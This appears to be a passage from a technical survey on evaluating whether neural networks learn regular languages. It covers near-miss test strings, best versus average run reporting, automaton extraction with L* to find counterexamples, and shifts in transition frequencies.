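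A cruder generator distorts the sample by picking at random, at each step, among the symbols that still allow a valid string. Suppose the alphabet has 64 letters and every string must contain aa. The pair rarely occurs by chance, so the generator usually has to add it at the end. At length 20, about 98 per cent of the strings would end in aa, and a network could pass by reading only the last two symbols. Butoi and colleagues avoid this by calculating, for each state, how likely each next symbol should be given the number of symbols left. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, in the extended version of *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, favour transitions that keep as many states as possible within reach, so that strings don't enter an absorbing state too early.

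Even a balanced sample can be easy to classify by counting 1s. A random string that contains 11 is about half 1s, while a random string without 11 is only about 28 per cent 1s. A program that answers "yes" whenever at least three eighths of the symbols are 1s would score 96 per cent on a balanced test at length 40. At length 500 it would almost never be wrong, because the share of 1s varies less in longer strings.

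Testing with near misses reveals this program. A near miss is a string outside the language that becomes a member after a single edit, such as 0100, which becomes 0110. In a long string, one edit barely changes the share of 1s, so the program usually gives the original and edited strings the same answer and scores about 50 per cent on such pairs.

Van der Poel and colleagues measured how much near misses matter across 1,800 regular languages. They trained simple RNNs, LSTMs, transformers and gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM) on random strings of 20 to 29 symbols, half of them in the language. They used three sizes of training set, for a total of 21,600 networks. They gave each network four tests, varying the length of the strings and whether they were random or came in pairs one edit apart. The table gives the average accuracy.

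| Length of test strings | Random strings | Pairs one edit apart |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 94.4% | 78.1% |
| 31–50 | 88.8% | 73.4% |

Accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on longer strings and about 16 on near misses. The GRUs scored 97.6 per cent on short random strings and 96.6 per cent on long ones, but only about 85 per cent on near misses of either length. A length test that used only random strings would not have revealed this weakness.

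The comparison probably understates the effect of length, since the longest test strings were less than twice as long as the longest training strings. The order reversed on languages that require counting modulo a fixed number, such as parity, where long random strings were harder than short near misses. This makes sense for parity because flipping any single bit changes the answer, so a random string is as close to the boundary as a near miss.

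Training on near misses does not always help. Butoi and colleagues included many of them in their training strings. For brackets nested up to three deep and for the repeated pattern 010101, they plotted the best transformer's loss against the number of edits separating an invalid string from the language. The transformer still did worst on strings one or two edits away.

On an accept-or-reject version of Cycle Navigation, the best RNN, LSTM and transformer each scored 93 per cent on strings of up to 500 symbols, but all three struggled with strings that had the right format and the wrong final digit. A program that checked only the format would score roughly 89 per cent if every edited string had a single edit, and more if some had several, so a model could score 93 per cent while hardly counting at all. When Delétang and colleagues asked only for the final position, guessing scored 20 per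 cent, which makes a failure much easier to see.

Some recent benchmarks still use random strings as invalid examples. *RELIC* (2025), which tests whether language models can tell if a string is valid under a grammar given in the prompt, draws these strings uniformly at random and discards only those that turn out to be valid.

### Best runs and average runs

The same set-up can produce some networks that pass and others that fail, so the score depends on which ones the researchers report. Delétang and colleagues reported best runs, which don't show how often an architecture succeeds.

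Butoi and colleagues report the average as well as the best run for parity. They used a separate set of strings, the validation set, to decide when to lower the learning rate, when to stop training and which version of the network to keep. The training strings had up to 40 symbols. The validation strings had up to 40 symbols in one experiment and up to 80 in the other. The test covered lengths 0 to 500.

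| Network | Mean of 10 runs, validation up to 40 | Standard deviation | Best of 40 runs, validation up to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 71% | 24 | 100% |
| LSTM | 90% | 20 | 100% |
| Transformer | 56% | 3 | 60% |

The RNN and the LSTM have equal best scores on parity but very different means, perhaps because some runs learned the rule and the others guessed. Eight perfect LSTMs and two guessing ones would give a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 20, exactly as in the table. Four perfect RNNs and six guessing ones would give a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of about 24. If this is what happened, no LSTM was 90 per cent accurate. The mean would measure how often training finds the rule, and the share of runs that pass would be a clearer way to report that.

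The transformer's figures probably don't reflect any success on long strings, because the test includes the training lengths. A network that is right up to length 60 and guesses after that would score 56 per cent, and one that is right up to length 100 would score 60 per cent.

The two experiments also test different things. The second trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols but used strings of up to 80 to help choose which version of each network to keep, which in effect extended the training range. This works for testing whether an architecture can learn the rule at all. Testing what an architecture does when nothing in the data favours the rule at longer lengths requires validation strings no longer than the training strings.

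The results in both columns were also chosen using test scores. The means are for whichever of four training objectives had the highest mean on the test, and the last column shows the run with the highest test score. Selecting a network this way requires already having the long test strings and their answers. Selection by validation often misses the best network. In one batch of ten transformers trained on even pairs, the network with the lowest validation loss was perfect on strings of up to 80 symbols but scored 92.3 per cent on the long test, while another network in the batch scored 100 per cent.

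### Searching for strings that the network gets wrong

If a network makes no mistakes on 1,000 random strings, we can be 95 per cent confident that it is wrong on at most 0.3 per cent of strings drawn in the same way. It could still fail on longer strings, or on kinds of string that this sampling rarely produces.

For a few tasks, researchers can test every case up to some length. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) tests networks on aⁿbⁿ with every n up to the largest in training, plus the next 1,000 values. This is feasible because the language has only one string for each n. For brackets, the exhaustive test covers only strings of up to 10 symbols, although the training strings could have up to 200. Parity has too many strings for an exhaustive test even at length 40.

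In the original version of their paper, Weiss and colleagues (2017) search for a network's errors by extracting an automaton from it. They use L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* selects strings, feeds them to the network and records the outputs. Two strings belong to the same state unless adding some ending to both produces different outputs. A network that has learned parity outputs "even" for the empty string, 0 and 11, and "odd" for 1. L* finds no ending that separates 0 or 11 from the empty string, so it proposes an automaton with two states.

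The difficult step is to check whether the proposed automaton matches the network on every string. The program divides the network's hidden states into regions and follows the network and the automaton side by side, one symbol at a time. Each region should always go with the same state of the automaton. If two strings lead to one region but to two different states, some ending makes the automaton accept one string and reject the other. The program adds this ending to both strings and runs them through the network:

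- If the network disagrees with the automaton on either string, that string is a counterexample. L* uses it to propose a better automaton.
- If the network agrees with the automaton on both, the region contains hidden states that behave differently. The program splits the region in two and starts again.

Every counterexample is genuine, because the program has run it through the network. In the box method of Omlin and Giles, by contrast, boxes that are too large can produce an automaton that misrepresents the network. The box method also becomes impractical for larger networks, since even two intervals per hidden unit give 2⁵⁰ boxes for 50 units.

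One LSTM was trained to recognise simple email addresses, which form a regular language. A valid address had a name, an @ sign, a domain and an ending such as .com or .net. The LSTM was right on all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings. In less than two seconds, the search found that the network also accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. That string has six characters, one fewer than the shortest valid address, so no test on longer strings would have included it. The search also found that the network accepted 2hs.net and 5x.nem, while random sampling found no errors in 400 seconds.

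A GRU trained to recognise balanced brackets mixed with ordinary letters had a similar weakness. It classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, and these had brackets nested up to 11 deep. Each counterexample from the search added one more level of nesting to the automaton, and after eight levels the search found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted. Random sampling reached only two levels in 400 seconds, because random strings rarely contain deeply nested brackets that balance.

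Random sampling works on easier languages. In the extended version of their paper, Weiss and colleagues report that up to 1,000 random strings per check were enough to extract the correct automaton for each of the seven Tomita languages, a common test set whose largest automata have only five states. They note that Mayr and Yovine proposed this simpler method in 2018 and analysed its statistical guarantee.

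The network and the automaton may still differ even if the search finds no counterexample. Suppose a network computes the capped counter, and one region contains all even counts and another contains all odd counts. The program reaches the odd region after one 1 and returns to the even region after two. Because it has already explored the even region, it stops following that path, never tries forty-one 1s, and accepts the two-state parity automaton.

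Weiss and colleagues found this problem in practice. They normally begin by splitting the hidden states into many regions and trying some extra random strings. When they skipped these two steps, the search accepted automata that were far too small. For LSTMs with 500 hidden units trained on ten-state automata, the extracted automata averaged fewer than two states and agreed with the networks on only about 55 per cent of strings. With the two steps, the extracted automata had ten states and agreed with the networks on every string tested.

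The method also works poorly on networks that have learned something complicated. After about three minutes on the email network, it had built a 134-state automaton that was hardly better than chance on the training strings. The search is therefore much better at showing that a network has failed than at describing what it learned instead.

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) points out that extraction methods which explore the hidden states step by step rely on a finite set of strings. In 2019, Weiss and colleagues published an extraction method for weighted automata, which give each string a number, such as a probability, instead of a yes or no. *DeepCover* (2024) uses extracted state machines to guide the testing of recurrent networks.

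Once researchers have extracted an automaton from a network, they can check exactly whether it matches the true one, because Moore's bound limits the length of the strings they need to test. It is less certain that the network itself always behaves like the extracted automaton, and this is also true of the automata that van Rossem and Saxe extracted from their parity networks. To be certain, researchers would have to prove that the network's hidden states stay in the right regions however long the input is, as Anselmi did for networks with as few as two units.

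### Changing how often each transition occurs

A network can also fail on strings of the lengths it was trained on if the automaton's transitions occur in different proportions than in training. Dan, Bastani and Roth (2022) studied this shift in *Understanding Robust Generalization in Learning Regular Languages*, using LSTMs trained on 3,200 strings. Their version of parity accepts strings with an odd number of 0s, so a 0 changes the state and a 1 does not.

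The accepted strings were generated by a random walk through the automaton. Each step had a 20 per cent chance of producing a 1 in the training data and an 85 per cent chance in the most extreme test. The paper describes the test strings as longer on average, but its probabilities imply an average of 19 symbols in both cases. The average number of 0s falls from 15 to 2, so the network has to hold its state through much longer runs of 1s, with more than five on average between one 0 and the next instead of fewer than one.

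The LSTM was perfect on new strings like those in training, but its accuracy fell to about 66 per cent on the test with 85 per cent. Half of that test consisted of rejected strings from the same source as in training, where the network made no errors. It must therefore have been wrong on about two thirds of the shifted strings, which is worse than guessing. Raising the number of training strings from 400 to 4,000 did not fix this.

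When Dan and colleagues also trained the network to report the automaton's state after every symbol, its accuracy on shifted strings rose from about 65 per cent to 98.7, 97.6 and 93.0 per cent on languages that count 0s modulo 3, 4 and 5. Liu and colleagues also trained their networks on the state after every symbol, which may explain why an LSTM stayed perfect when they changed the share of 1s. Another extra task, counting 0s up to a limit, doesn't require knowing the automaton but added only 5 to 8 percentage points.

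Networks trained on strings with long runs of 1s did well on strings with short runs, but networks trained on short runs did not do well on long ones. Dan and colleagues attribute this to string length, though the average string lengths are equal, so run length is a more likely reason.

They also proved limits on how much a shift in symbol probabilities can raise the error rate when all strings have the same length T. Let S be the number of states and ε the largest change in the symbol probabilities at any state. The error rate can rise by at most 2T·Sᵀ⁺¹·ε for a network that learns only the final answer, and by at most 2T²·ε for one that learns the separate transitions. For parity (S = 2) with T = 20, the first limit is about 84 million times ε and the second is 800 times ε. These are worst-case limits, and the LSTMs trained only on final answers made far fewer errors than such limits allow.

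### Length compared with other shifts

Length is convenient to vary because researchers don't need to guess which regularity in the training data the network relies on. Varying it is also the only way to find some errors, such as the counter capped at 40 or a hidden state that drifts slowly.

A longer string changes many things at once, including a transformer's positions and attention weights, so the cause of a failure is hard to identify. Changing the symbol frequencies at a fixed length keeps the positions used in training, so a failure is easier to attribute to the learned rule.

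Which test is more demanding depends on the automaton. Length is a strong test for parity and other automata in which later input never erases the effect of earlier input, as the results on modular counting in *MLRegTest* suggest. It is a weak test for a language such as the strings that contain 11, where near misses are far more informative. For the flip-flop, the distance back to the last write matters more than the length of the string.

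Changing string length and the share of 1s together can reveal errors that changing either alone would miss. A parity counter capped at 300 passes the standard length test and makes no errors on strings of 40 symbols, whatever the share of 1s. But when nine symbols in ten are 1s, a string of 500 typically contains about 450 of them, and the counter does no better than guessing.
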